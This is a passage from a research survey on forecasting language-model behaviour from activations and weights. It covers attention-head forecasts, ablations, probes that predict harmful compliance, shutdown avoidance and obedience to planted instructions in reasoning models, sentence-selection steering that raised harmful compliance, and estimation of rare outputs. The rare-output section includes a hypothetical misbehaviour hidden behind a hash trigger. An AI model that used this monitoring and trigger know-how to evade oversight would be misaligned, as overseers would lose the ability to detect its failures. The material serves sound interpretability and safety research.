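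The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A model that moves the first auxiliary begins its question with "Doesn't", while one that follows the sentence's structure begins with "Does". All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split into two clusters on sentences like this one.

The team looked for a head in the first three layers that gave the main clause's auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention just before the model produced the question. The head had to do this on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The published precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply the following counts.

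| | Follows sentence structure | Moves the first auxiliary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 26 | 79 |

Of the models with the head, 76% followed the structure of the sentence, compared with 40% of those without it. But a forecaster who always predicted that a model would follow the structure would be right for 53 models (67%), while one who checked for the head would be right for 57 (72%), a gain of only five percentage points. Predicting whether a model belonged to the hierarchical cluster instead gave an AUROC of 0.76.

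The team describes these as heads that detect the main auxiliary, but the main auxiliary always came first in the familiar sentences, so a head that simply favoured the first auxiliary would have met the same criterion. This might explain some of the 14 models that had the head but followed the other rule.

### Removing the patterns

Li and colleagues tested whether the parenthesis models use their hierarchical heads by flattening the attention in every head, so that each position gave equal weight to all the positions it could attend to. This removes the attention patterns but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

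Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the unfamiliar strings, as expected if those heads helped them apply the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more. Both types of head were about equally associated with the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads had been suppressing it. The team got the same result when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern, and a weaker version of it when they flattened one head at a time.

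All the unfamiliar strings end with equal counts, which may be why the sign-matching heads interfere. On `())(()`, such a head puts its weight on the five symbols that are in order and little on the one that isn't, so later computation may receive little information about the violation. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either side effects of learning the nesting rule or mechanisms that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They don't think the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but made these heads more common.

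The result is less paradoxical than it seems, because the team classified heads for the ablation test by their attention on unfamiliar strings, whereas the forecasts had used attention on familiar ones. Heads can change type between the two, and a quarter of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When the team classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The heads behind the forecasts may therefore support the rule more often than the main result suggests. The reversal is real, but researchers can identify the heads it concerns only by running the model on unfamiliar strings, which also gives them the model's answers.

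Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the effect on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with the effect on unfamiliar ones ($\rho = 0.24$). The correlation may be weak partly because of noise, since the effects on familiar strings were so small. They were small because a model can compare the counts by attending equally to every symbol, and the counts are enough to classify every familiar string.

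Li and colleagues propose that models have backup mechanisms that make up for the ablated attention patterns on familiar strings but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that an ablation with little effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. A researcher who tested these models only on familiar strings would have wrongly inferred that the attention patterns hardly matter on unfamiliar ones.

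When the team ablated the relevant heads in the 59 English models that had them, the average probability of the structure-following answer changed by less than one percentage point, so these models did not show the same reversal. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads were useful for forecasting the rule but did not noticeably support or suppress it.

### Whether an explanation must name a cause

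The same group had used the parenthesis task in an earlier workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), which challenged the view that only causal intervention can explain what a model does. The later paper defends this position using instrumentalism, the view in the philosophy of science that a theory's purpose is to predict what people can observe, whether or not its entities are real. Realists hold instead that the entities in a good scientific theory, such as quarks, exist and act on the world. Li and colleagues treat hierarchical structure as part of their theory of how a model behaves, without requiring it to be the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

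Other sciences rely heavily on correlations. Geneticists, for instance, have linked red hair to differences in how painkillers work without editing anyone's genes. Interventions can also mislead. CRISPR gene editing can activate a tumour-suppressing protein, and experimenters may then unintentionally select cells in which this protein's response is defective, which distorts research on cancer genes.

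Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist standard. For them, a valid explanation in this field concerns the network itself, refers to real entities in it, traces the causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. They contrast this with statistical explanation, in which $X$ explains $Y$ whenever

$$P(Y \mid X) \ne P(Y)$$

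Hierarchical heads meet the statistical standard because a model that has one is more likely to follow the nesting rule. Predicting well is not enough to meet the causal standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer. They call matching only the model's outputs behavioural faithfulness, and consider it weaker.

The two sides are partly explaining different things. Li and colleagues need only a claim about what the model computes, namely that it follows the nesting rule. A hierarchical head can be good evidence for that even if the head plays no part in the computation. Anyone who wanted to change the rule by editing a head would also need to know how the model computes it. They would need evidence that the head makes the model follow the rule, and the ablations refute this for the sign-matching heads. In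 a model with such heads, they might strengthen the rule they meant to remove.

Researchers still disagree about which kind of knowledge makes forecasts reliable when conditions change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to separate three kinds of claim, and illustrates it with a model that refuses harmful requests.

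| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Researchers can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse this prompt? | It would have done so in this one case |

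Evidence at one level doesn't support claims at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. A forecast from hierarchical heads is evidence of association, and it is sound as long as nobody presents it as evidence of a mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues object to relying on such forecasts because a correlation doesn't show when it will stop holding. They criticise the pragmatic approach of Nanda, Engels and colleagues, who judge methods by success on well-chosen tasks, for the same reason. Success on one task carries over to another only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. Joshi and colleagues hope a causal account will identify the assumption that has to hold, so that researchers can check it before relying on a forecast.

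But an ordinary ablation doesn't provide such an account. By their own table, it supports conclusions only about the conditions researchers tested, as the weak correlation between familiar and unfamiliar strings illustrates. The realist standard is also hard to apply consistently because, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field doesn't yet have a shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

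The results on parentheses are evidence against dismissing attention patterns altogether. Lee and colleagues rate attention as failing all three of their standards, including prediction, but here it predicted behaviour on a new kind of input. A pattern that fits familiar data can still mislead. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* compares models with versions whose internal representations have been simplified. The simplified versions generally matched the originals less well on out-of-distribution data. Some failed to generalise where the original succeeded, and others generalised better than the original.

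### Using a mechanism to construct a failure

The causal approach has also produced a successful forecast in a much larger model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks. In text with lines of at most 50 characters, the model has to estimate whether the next word will fit, although its input is tokens with no character counts. In their main example, the current line has 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its full stop. The model correctly gives a line break the highest probability, 0.79.

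The team traced the computation in stages. Attention heads in the first layers use the number of tokens and their lengths to estimate how many characters the current line has so far. The model represents this count as a position along a curve in a small part of its activation space. Other heads compare the count with the length of earlier lines and put more weight on the previous line break as the current line approaches that length. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

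Interventions supported this account. Ablating the part of the activations that contains the count greatly affected predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. The team could also change whether the model ended the line in the "aluminum" example by replacing the count with the average activations for other counts.

The case also shows that an accurate probe can mislead. The model stores the character count along a curve, and the later comparison depends on rotating that curve, which would be impossible with a single line. Yet a linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), which might suggest that the model stores it along a straight line.

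Gurnee and colleagues then looked for an input that would mislead the model by checking what the counting heads did in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attended to the symbols "@@" instead. These symbols mark the start of a new section in such records, so it can make sense to count characters from them. If the account was right, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disturb the count even when the line stayed the same length.

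The heads did divide their attention between the line break and the inserted symbols, and the model no longer predicted the line break as before. Inserting the symbols also misled the model when the team asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

They tried 180 pairs of characters to find out whether any odd insertion would have the same effect. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break but left it as the most likely token. A few disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these were pairs used in code or to separate pieces of text. A pair's effect on the line break prediction correlated with how much it diverted the counting heads' attention.

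This success is more specific than the forecasts from hierarchical heads because it concerns a particular input to a particular model. However, the account predicted only that "@@" would disturb the line break, not by how much or what the model would write instead. The team measured how distracting the other pairs were by running the model on them, so that correlation isn't a forecast. The search through 180 pairs also found several other disruptive ones, so someone without access to the model's internals could have found such inputs by trial and error. The causal account reduced the search and gave a reason for the failure.

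The method was partly observational. Gurnee and colleagues knew from the causal account which heads mattered, but they found "@@" by observing where those heads attended in other text. Li and colleagues used attention in a similar way, but they compared many models rather than different kinds of text in one model.

### One large model instead of many small ones

The predictive value of a hierarchical head is known from a population of 270 parenthesis classifiers. Someone who trained a similar 271st classifier could look for a hierarchical head and use the record of the other 270 to predict how the new model will behave. Nobody has such a record for a large language model, and a developer can't train hundreds of versions to find out how often a given attention pattern goes with a given behaviour.

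The record might come from smaller models, but there is limited evidence that it would transfer. Predictions based on the heads scored 0.73 within groups of models whose depth and weight decay were new to the predictors, but those models were still tiny networks trained on the same strings. For English questions, the team had to define a new kind of head. They could reuse the general idea of looking for attention that reflects structure, but not the measured association between a particular pattern and a particular rule.

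Misleading matches are also more likely in large models, which can have thousands of heads. Some of those heads would probably meet a similar criterion whichever rule the model followed. The English models had only 24 heads in the layers that the team examined, yet 14 of the 26 models that moved the first auxiliary had a head that met the criterion. Li and colleagues add that individual heads matter less in larger models, and that interpretable structure is harder to find when researchers don't already know the possible rules.

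Researchers who can state both parenthesis rules can simply run the model on `())(()`, which is easier than forecasting its behaviour from attention. Such a forecast becomes valuable when nobody can list the inputs on which a model might go wrong. Li and colleagues have this use in mind when they compare their aim to the tolerances that engineers specify for instruments, but they haven't tested forecasts in that situation. Without a list of possible rules, it is also unclear which attention patterns to look for.

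Correlations across a population are more directly useful for choosing between models. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) cites earlier findings that image classifiers are often more accurate when their final-layer activations vary in only a few dimensions, but describes the evidence as less clear when the data change. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, got better results by comparing circuits, the small subnetworks that produce a model's predictions for each class of image. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style of picture and the circuit for class $j$ in another, with $c$ classes in all. Their score is

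$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}$$

The score is high when a model uses much the same circuit for a class in every style and different circuits for different classes. Across 48 models, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures based on activations. The 48 models combine four architectures with four training methods and three types of regularisation, so those settings alone might predict much of the ranking, as depth and weight decay did for the parenthesis models. Users also can't tell from a ranking which pictures a particular model will get wrong.

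With a single model, researchers can instead look for correlations across inputs, as they do with correctness probes, but the activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried did not help with unexpected behaviour in conversations. A causal account like the one from Gurnee and colleagues does not require a population of models. However, they describe their geometric analysis as time-consuming for researchers, and it explains only how one model places line breaks.

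## Forecasting a reasoning model's conclusion before it is written

A correctness probe that reads activations at the end of a question can't use anything the model works out while reasoning towards an answer. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a model may refuse a request after initially planning how to help with it. Several groups have therefore used probes that read activations during the reasoning to forecast how it will end.

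### A range of possible endings

Because software normally draws each token at random, the same half-finished reasoning can end in different ways. Let $q$ be the prompt and $c_{1:k}$ the first $k$ sentences of the reasoning. Let $B(r)$ be 1 if the full response $r$ shows some behaviour, such as a refusal, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the behaviour at that point is

$$p_k = P\left(B(r) = 1 \mid q, c_{1:k}\right)$$

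This depends on every way the text could continue, so researchers estimate it. They give the model the same unfinished text $N$ times, let it finish each time, and count the results:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B(r_i)$$

If 14 of 20 continuations end in a refusal, the estimate is 0.7. A probe has to predict that number using only the activations at the end of sentence $k$. The estimate might be 0.9 or 0.3 one sentence later.

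Twenty continuations give only a rough estimate. For an estimate of 0.7, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 20} \approx 0.10$, so the true probability could easily be 0.6 or 0.8. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses 16 continuations for each point. Sampling noise also limits how well any probe can score. If the true probability is 0.7 and the label comes from ten continuations, a probe that predicts exactly 0.7 will still miss the label by 0.11 on average.

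### Six behaviours in four models

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six behaviours in four open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the behaviours are multiple-choice answers: choosing a smaller reward now over a larger one later, seeking wealth, and trying to avoid shutdown. The other three are complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction that someone has planted in the text the model is processing, and siding with a user whom Reddit readers judged to be in the wrong.

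They first sampled ten responses to each prompt. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. They then cut every response after each sentence and sampled ten continuations from each cut (30 for the smallest model). Small differences in wording sometimes accompanied large differences in outcome. On one harmful request, the smallest model had a 70% chance of complying after a first sentence that opened with "Okay, so I need to", and a 40% chance after one that opened with "Alright, so I need to".

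The team trained a linear probe on activations from 100 prompts and tested it on 100 others. For every model and behaviour, the average gap between the probe's forecasts and the estimated probabilities was smaller than the gap from always predicting the dataset's mean. The probe was typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 on the three behaviours with free-form answers and by 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice ones. It correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not 64% to 91% of the time.

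These baselines are weak. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, complied with only 15.7% of the harmful requests, so always forecasting a refusal would usually be right. Predicting the dataset mean also ignores the prompt. Suppose a model always refuses half of the prompts and always complies with the rest. Predicting 0.5 every time gives an error of 0.5, while a probe that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt has no error, even if it uses nothing from the reasoning.

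A better baseline, which Kortukov and colleagues did not include, would be a classifier that reads the prompt and the reasoning so far as text. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, makes part of this comparison. Before the reasoning began, probes did only modestly better than a simple classifier based on the words of the prompt. They did much better after the reasoning, but the classifier still used only the prompt and so lacked most of the text available by then.

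Kortukov and colleagues also trained a probe only on activations from final answers. It could recognise behaviour that had already happened but forecast it poorly from earlier sentences. They conclude that models represent future behaviour separately from behaviour already in the text. The probe may instead have forecast poorly because activations during reasoning differ in many ways from the final-answer activations it was trained on.

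### Steering by choosing sentences

The team then used the forecasts to change what the models did. At each step, the model wrote ten candidate sentences. A probe made a forecast from the activations at the end of each one, and the program kept the sentence with the highest or lowest forecast.

| Behaviour and model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the smaller, earlier reward (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) | 5.1% | 46.2% | 88.9% |
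| Complies with a harmful request (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| Complies with a harmful request (gpt-oss-20b) | 3.3% | 15.7% | 43.3% |
| Obeys a planted instruction (Qwen3-14B) | 72.7% | 79.3% | 87.7% |
| Seeks wealth (gpt-oss-20b) | 6.3% | 7.7% | 25.3% |

This is better evidence than the error scores that the probe tracks the reasoning. All ten candidates continue the same text, so a probe that detected only the type of prompt could not distinguish between them, and using it to choose one would leave the behaviour about the same.

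The experiment also shows that the sentences a model writes affect what it does later. It doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads, because the team never edited those activations. A sentence such as "I shouldn't help with this" makes a refusal more likely whether a probe, a person or another language model selects it. Testing whether the probe's direction affects the model's behavior would require changing the activations along that direction without changing the text. The team compared their method with ordinary activation steering, but they took the steering direction from final answers, so the comparison doesn't test the probe's direction either.

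### Probes against readers of the same text

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a reader throughout the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The probe forecast which multiple-choice option the model would pick. The reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the text of the reasoning up to that point.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe was accurate from the start, and the reader reached similar accuracy only later. For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's final answer before the reasoning began. The model then went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both predictors started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate. The team calls reasoning "performative"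 when a model keeps deliberating in text after its answer can already be read from its internals.

But the instructions put the reader at a disadvantage, because it had to reply "N/A" unless the reasoning had settled on an answer. Gemini can probably answer many MMLU questions correctly by itself, and if DeepSeek-R1 can too, a reader allowed to guess would often have forecast DeepSeek-R1's choice from the question alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the text doesn't show how settled the answer is, but weaker evidence that forecasting the answer requires the activations.

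*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compared how well a linear probe, GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students could forecast whether a model would answer a harmful request safely. The probe did best on the 60 cases. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

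On a larger test, the result depended on the measure. An F1 score combines the share of answers forecast as safe that were safe with the share of safe answers that the predictor found. It depends on the predictor's threshold for calling an answer safe. PR-AUC summarises the trade-off between the two rates across all thresholds.

| Target model | F1, probe | F1, best text method | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text method |
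|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

By the second measure, text classifiers did slightly better than the probe on one model and clearly better on another, although their developers had built them to judge finished responses rather than forecast conclusions. Chan and colleagues conclude that the probe outperforms every text-based method, but that is true for these models only by the first measure.

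### A reader with training

The large language models used as readers in these comparisons were not trained on the target's record, though GPT-4.1's prompt included 100 labelled examples. Chan and colleagues trained a smaller language model, ModernBERT, to forecast safety from the text of the target's reasoning, but it did worse than the probe. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a copy of the target model to read one complete response, including the prompt and the reasoning, and forecast what the target would do in further runs.

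One task is to forecast rerun consistency, the probability that another run on the same prompt gives the same answer. If seven of nine other runs agree with the observed one, the correct forecast is about 0.78. The other task is to forecast counterfactual sensitivity, which is how much the answers change when the prompt changes. Suppose a model answers "true" to a logic problem in all ten runs, but in only three of ten after researchers delete a clause from the problem. That clause has a score of 0.7, and a clause that makes no difference has a score of zero.

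The table gives the rank correlations between forecasts and measured values for one target, Qwen3.5-2B.

| Predictor | Rerun consistency | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same response | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4, reading the same response | 0.224 | 0.417 |

A small trained reader can therefore get much more from a response than a far stronger untrained one. If a probe beats an untrained reader, the information may still be in the text. In one ablation, with OLMo-3-7B-Think as the target, Levy and colleagues left the copy unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it, which amounts to a probe on the target's own activations. The probe scored 0.475 on rerun consistency and 0.245 on counterfactual sensitivity, below the fully trained forecaster's 0.568 and 0.723.

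The forecaster also did better when it started from the target's weights than from random ones. That doesn't show special access, because a network with random weights has to learn to process text from scratch. A better comparison would be a forecaster that starts from another trained model of similar size, as in the cross-prediction experiments.

It is also unclear how much the forecaster relies on the reasoning. Without it, the correlation for rerun consistency fell from 0.568 to 0.316, while the correlation for counterfactual sensitivity fell from 0.723 to 0.714. Only the first drop is substantial, although Levy and colleagues describe both that way. On counterfactual sensitivity, the forecaster did almost as well with just the prompt and the answer, perhaps because it had learned which kinds of clause usually decide such problems.

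Much of what the trained forecaster learned was specific to its training data. On a dataset it had not trained on, its correlations for rerun consistency were between 0.005 and 0.242, and they recovered only partly after further training. Claude Opus 4.6, which forecast by reading, did well on a third task, predicting whether the target's answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. It scored 0.768, compared with 0.732 for a forecaster trained directly on that task and 0.800 for one that had first learned counterfactual sensitivity.

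Levy and colleagues present their method as an alternative to explanation. A user can learn from it which clause an answer probably depends on, and that is often why people want an explanation. But the forecaster doesn't show how the model used the clause, or when its own forecasts will fail.

### How forecasts change during reasoning

A single forecast doesn't show when the outcome became predictable. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a probe at every token in seven reasoning models to forecast whether the model would give a harmful response and whether it would get a maths problem wrong. They studied the resulting sequence of forecasts, which they call a probe trajectory.

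Forecasts from a single token's activations were too unstable to follow, moving by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. The team therefore combined all the tokens so far. If $z_{i,j}$ is the value of feature $j$ at token $i$, the probe at token $t$ uses the highest value up to that point:

$$\tilde{z}_{t,j} = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_{i,j}$$

On average, this raised the AUROC for harmful responses from 0.720 to 0.925. Boppana and colleagues had a similar problem with single-token probes, which performed near chance. They got good forecasts only after training a probe to weight the tokens of a long passage.

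Forecasts of maths errors were nearly as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end, while forecasts of harmful responses kept improving as the reasoning went on. When a model was going to respond safely to a harmful request, the forecast probability of harm tended to drop as the model moved from reading the prompt to reasoning. The early forecasts of maths errors may mostly reflect how hard the problem is, which probes can detect from the question alone.

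Chrabąszcz and colleagues also asked three language models to read the reasoning and forecast harm. On Qwen3-14B's reasoning, the best of the three had an AUROC of 0.848, against 0.959 for the probe. The difference was much smaller for the larger of two Gemma 4 models (0.791 against 0.817). Unlike the probe, the three language models were not trained on labelled examples.

To train the probe behind these scores, they gave the model texts from a safety dataset, asked it whether each was harmful, and used the dataset's labels as the correct answers. The probe was not trained on the model's later behavior, yet it was almost as accurate as one that was (0.959 against 0.972 for Qwen3-14B). It may therefore largely detect harmful content in the prompt and reasoning, which usually comes before a harmful response. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be the natural comparison.

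The most useful cases are those where the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful, or the reverse, because someone reading only the reasoning would predict the response wrongly. These mismatches made up 3% to 12% of all cases. At a setting that raised false alarms in 5% of cases, the probes caught only about 40% of the mismatches.

The team then trained a second classifier on features of each trajectory, including its average, trend and fluctuations. This classifier helped most where the original probe had failed on a new dataset, but some of those gains don't require information about timing. On one dataset, the probe for the smaller Gemma 4 model scored 0.307, which means it usually ranked safe cases above harmful ones. Reversing its forecasts would raise the score to 0.693. A second classifier trained on that dataset reached 0.933, and some of the gain probably came from learning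 to reverse the scores.

### Forecasting the answer's activations

Researchers had looked for signs of later text in activations before reasoning models became common. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) decoded several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, forecast something less specific but much further ahead, the average activation over a whole answer. Let $x$ be the prompt, $s$ the random choices made while the model writes, and $a_t$ the activations at token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens. They predict

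$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\right]$$

from the activations at one layer while the model reads the prompt. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500,000 prompts four times each and trained several kinds of predictor on the results. The best explained 88% of the variance between held-out prompts, and 76% and 72% on two datasets of a different kind.

Much of this variance probably reflects subject and format. Anyone who reads a request for a recipe, for example, could forecast that the answer will be about cooking. In a related test, He and Jiralerspong gave the prompts to an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used its activations to predict the averages for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

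| Target model | Variance explained from the target's own activations | Variance explained from Qwen2.5's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 84.6% | 81.9% |

Most of the forecast therefore comes from information that another model can get by reading the same prompt. The target's own activations still helped, and for Qwen3.5 the unexplained variance was about a third larger without them. That difference may come from information specific to the target, or Qwen2.5 may represent some prompts less well.

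The team also tested whether the forecasts help predict unexpected behaviour, such as deception. They trained a classifier to recognise such behaviour from the activations of real answers, then applied the classifier to the forecast activations. This worked better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations in all four groups of behaviour they tested, though some of the gains were small. Since the forecast can't contain more information than the activations it comes from, its advantage presumably comes from training. The predictor learned how prompts relate to answers from 500,000 ordinary prompts, while the direct method learned from about 1,600 labelled prompts. The study has no baseline that predicts the behaviour from the prompt's text.

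### A readable signal or a plan

A forecast may be more accurate than any reader's and still rest on information that the model never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses rhyming couplets to distinguish information the model uses from information it doesn't. Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The paper examines whether the model has prepared the rhyme by the time it reaches the line break.

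In ordinary text, probes were less accurate the further ahead the token they had to predict. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. In the couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes did far better there. Probes at the line break also beat those at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. The difference was clearly above zero in the largest model of each of three families.

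The comparison with ordinary text rules out the possibility that any distant token is this easy to read, but it leaves open a simpler explanation than planning. The first line ends in "fright", so a list of words that rhyme with it would also help predict the second line's ending. The activations at the line break could contain the sound of "fright" merely because attention copied it from the preceding word.

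Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching. They ran a model on one line ending in "fright" and another ending in "fear", copied activations from the second run into the first, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". They tested five such pairs on each of 14 models. The table shows the results for four of the models with every layer patched at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
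|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break; in the other 13 models, its effect on the rhyme was at most 7%. At the end of the second line, those models appear to attend back to the word "fright" itself. The information at the line break is still readable, so an observer with a probe could forecast the rhyme correctly and be wrong about how the model produces it.

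In Gemma 3 27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, mainly through five attention heads. Copying only what those heads passed on from the last word changed the rhyme 57% of the time. Replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer changed it 63% of the time. These rates are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of lines.

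A model that uses stored information about a rhyme may still not be planning. According to Kortukov and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a plan to influence both the future word and the words that lead up to it. For example, a model that plans to end on "night" should choose earlier words that make "night" fit. Ma and Rui measured the rhyme but not the words leading up to it.

Researchers could run the same test on reasoning models. They could copy the activations that a probe reads from one run into another that is heading for a different outcome, then check whether the ending changes while the text written so far stays the same. Kortukov and colleagues have not done this, so their probes could be detecting either a decision the model will act on or a by-product like the one at most models' line breaks.

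## Estimating rare outputs and guaranteed accuracy from weights

Predicting a model's behavior without running it is useful when the question covers a whole range of inputs, most of which nobody will ever try. For a single known prompt, one can usually just run the model, as Binder and colleagues conceded about their own tasks.

Suppose a model gives a harmful output on one input in a billion. A million random test runs will produce no harmful outputs 99.9% of the time. From a clean result, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million. At a billion requests a day, that bound allows up to about 3,000 harmful outputs daily, although the true rate would produce about one.

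Sampling also can't guarantee how a model behaves on every input unless the tester tries them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-token prompts. Researchers have therefore tried to use models' internals to estimate how often a rare output occurs, or to prove a minimum accuracy.

### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They used Transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The task was to estimate how often a particular token $t$ gets the highest logit:

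$$p = P_{x \sim D}\left(\arg\max_i M_i(x) = t\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $M_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$ on input $x$. The true probabilities ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, and each method could run the model 65,536 times. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would usually find no examples of the rare output. To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on about four billion inputs of each kind, which was practical only because the models were tiny.

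Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for having searched. If the search draws inputs from a distribution $q$ instead of the original $D$, each success counts in proportion to how likely that input was originally:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{D(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,\mathbf{1}\left[x_j \text{ produces } t\right]$$

For example, if the search makes the relevant inputs a million times more likely and 1% of its samples succeed, the estimate is $0.01 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-8}$. One version of the search uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats positions independently, so it can miss tokens that raise the logit only in combination. Another version takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring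 inputs with a high target logit.

Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a target token without finding an input that produces it. The simplest version measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on ordinary inputs and fits a normal distribution to these gaps. If the average gap is 10, with a standard deviation of 2, the gap has to shrink by at least five standard deviations for the target to have the highest logit, which has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. A more elaborate version splits each final activation into its component along one chosen direction and the remainder. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, so it can combine any first part with any second part. From 65,536 real activations it gets about four billion artificial ones, and it counts how many would produce the target.

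Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

This loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability. An estimate ten times too low therefore has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, whether the true probability is $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-5}$. An estimate of zero has infinite loss.

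Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. The search that treats positions independently did better on the smaller models, while the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton use the cryptographic function SHA-256 to illustrate a limit of searching that this comparison doesn't test. SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. If a model misbehaved only when those bits matched a particular value, no feasible search would find an input that triggers the misbehavior. But someone who understood the mechanism could treat the bits as random and estimate the probability of misbehavior at $2^{-256}$. Similarly, adversarial training corrects a model on bad inputs that somebody has found, whereas training a model to lower a good estimate of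 its failure probability could also remove failures that nobody has found.

### Better searches in larger models

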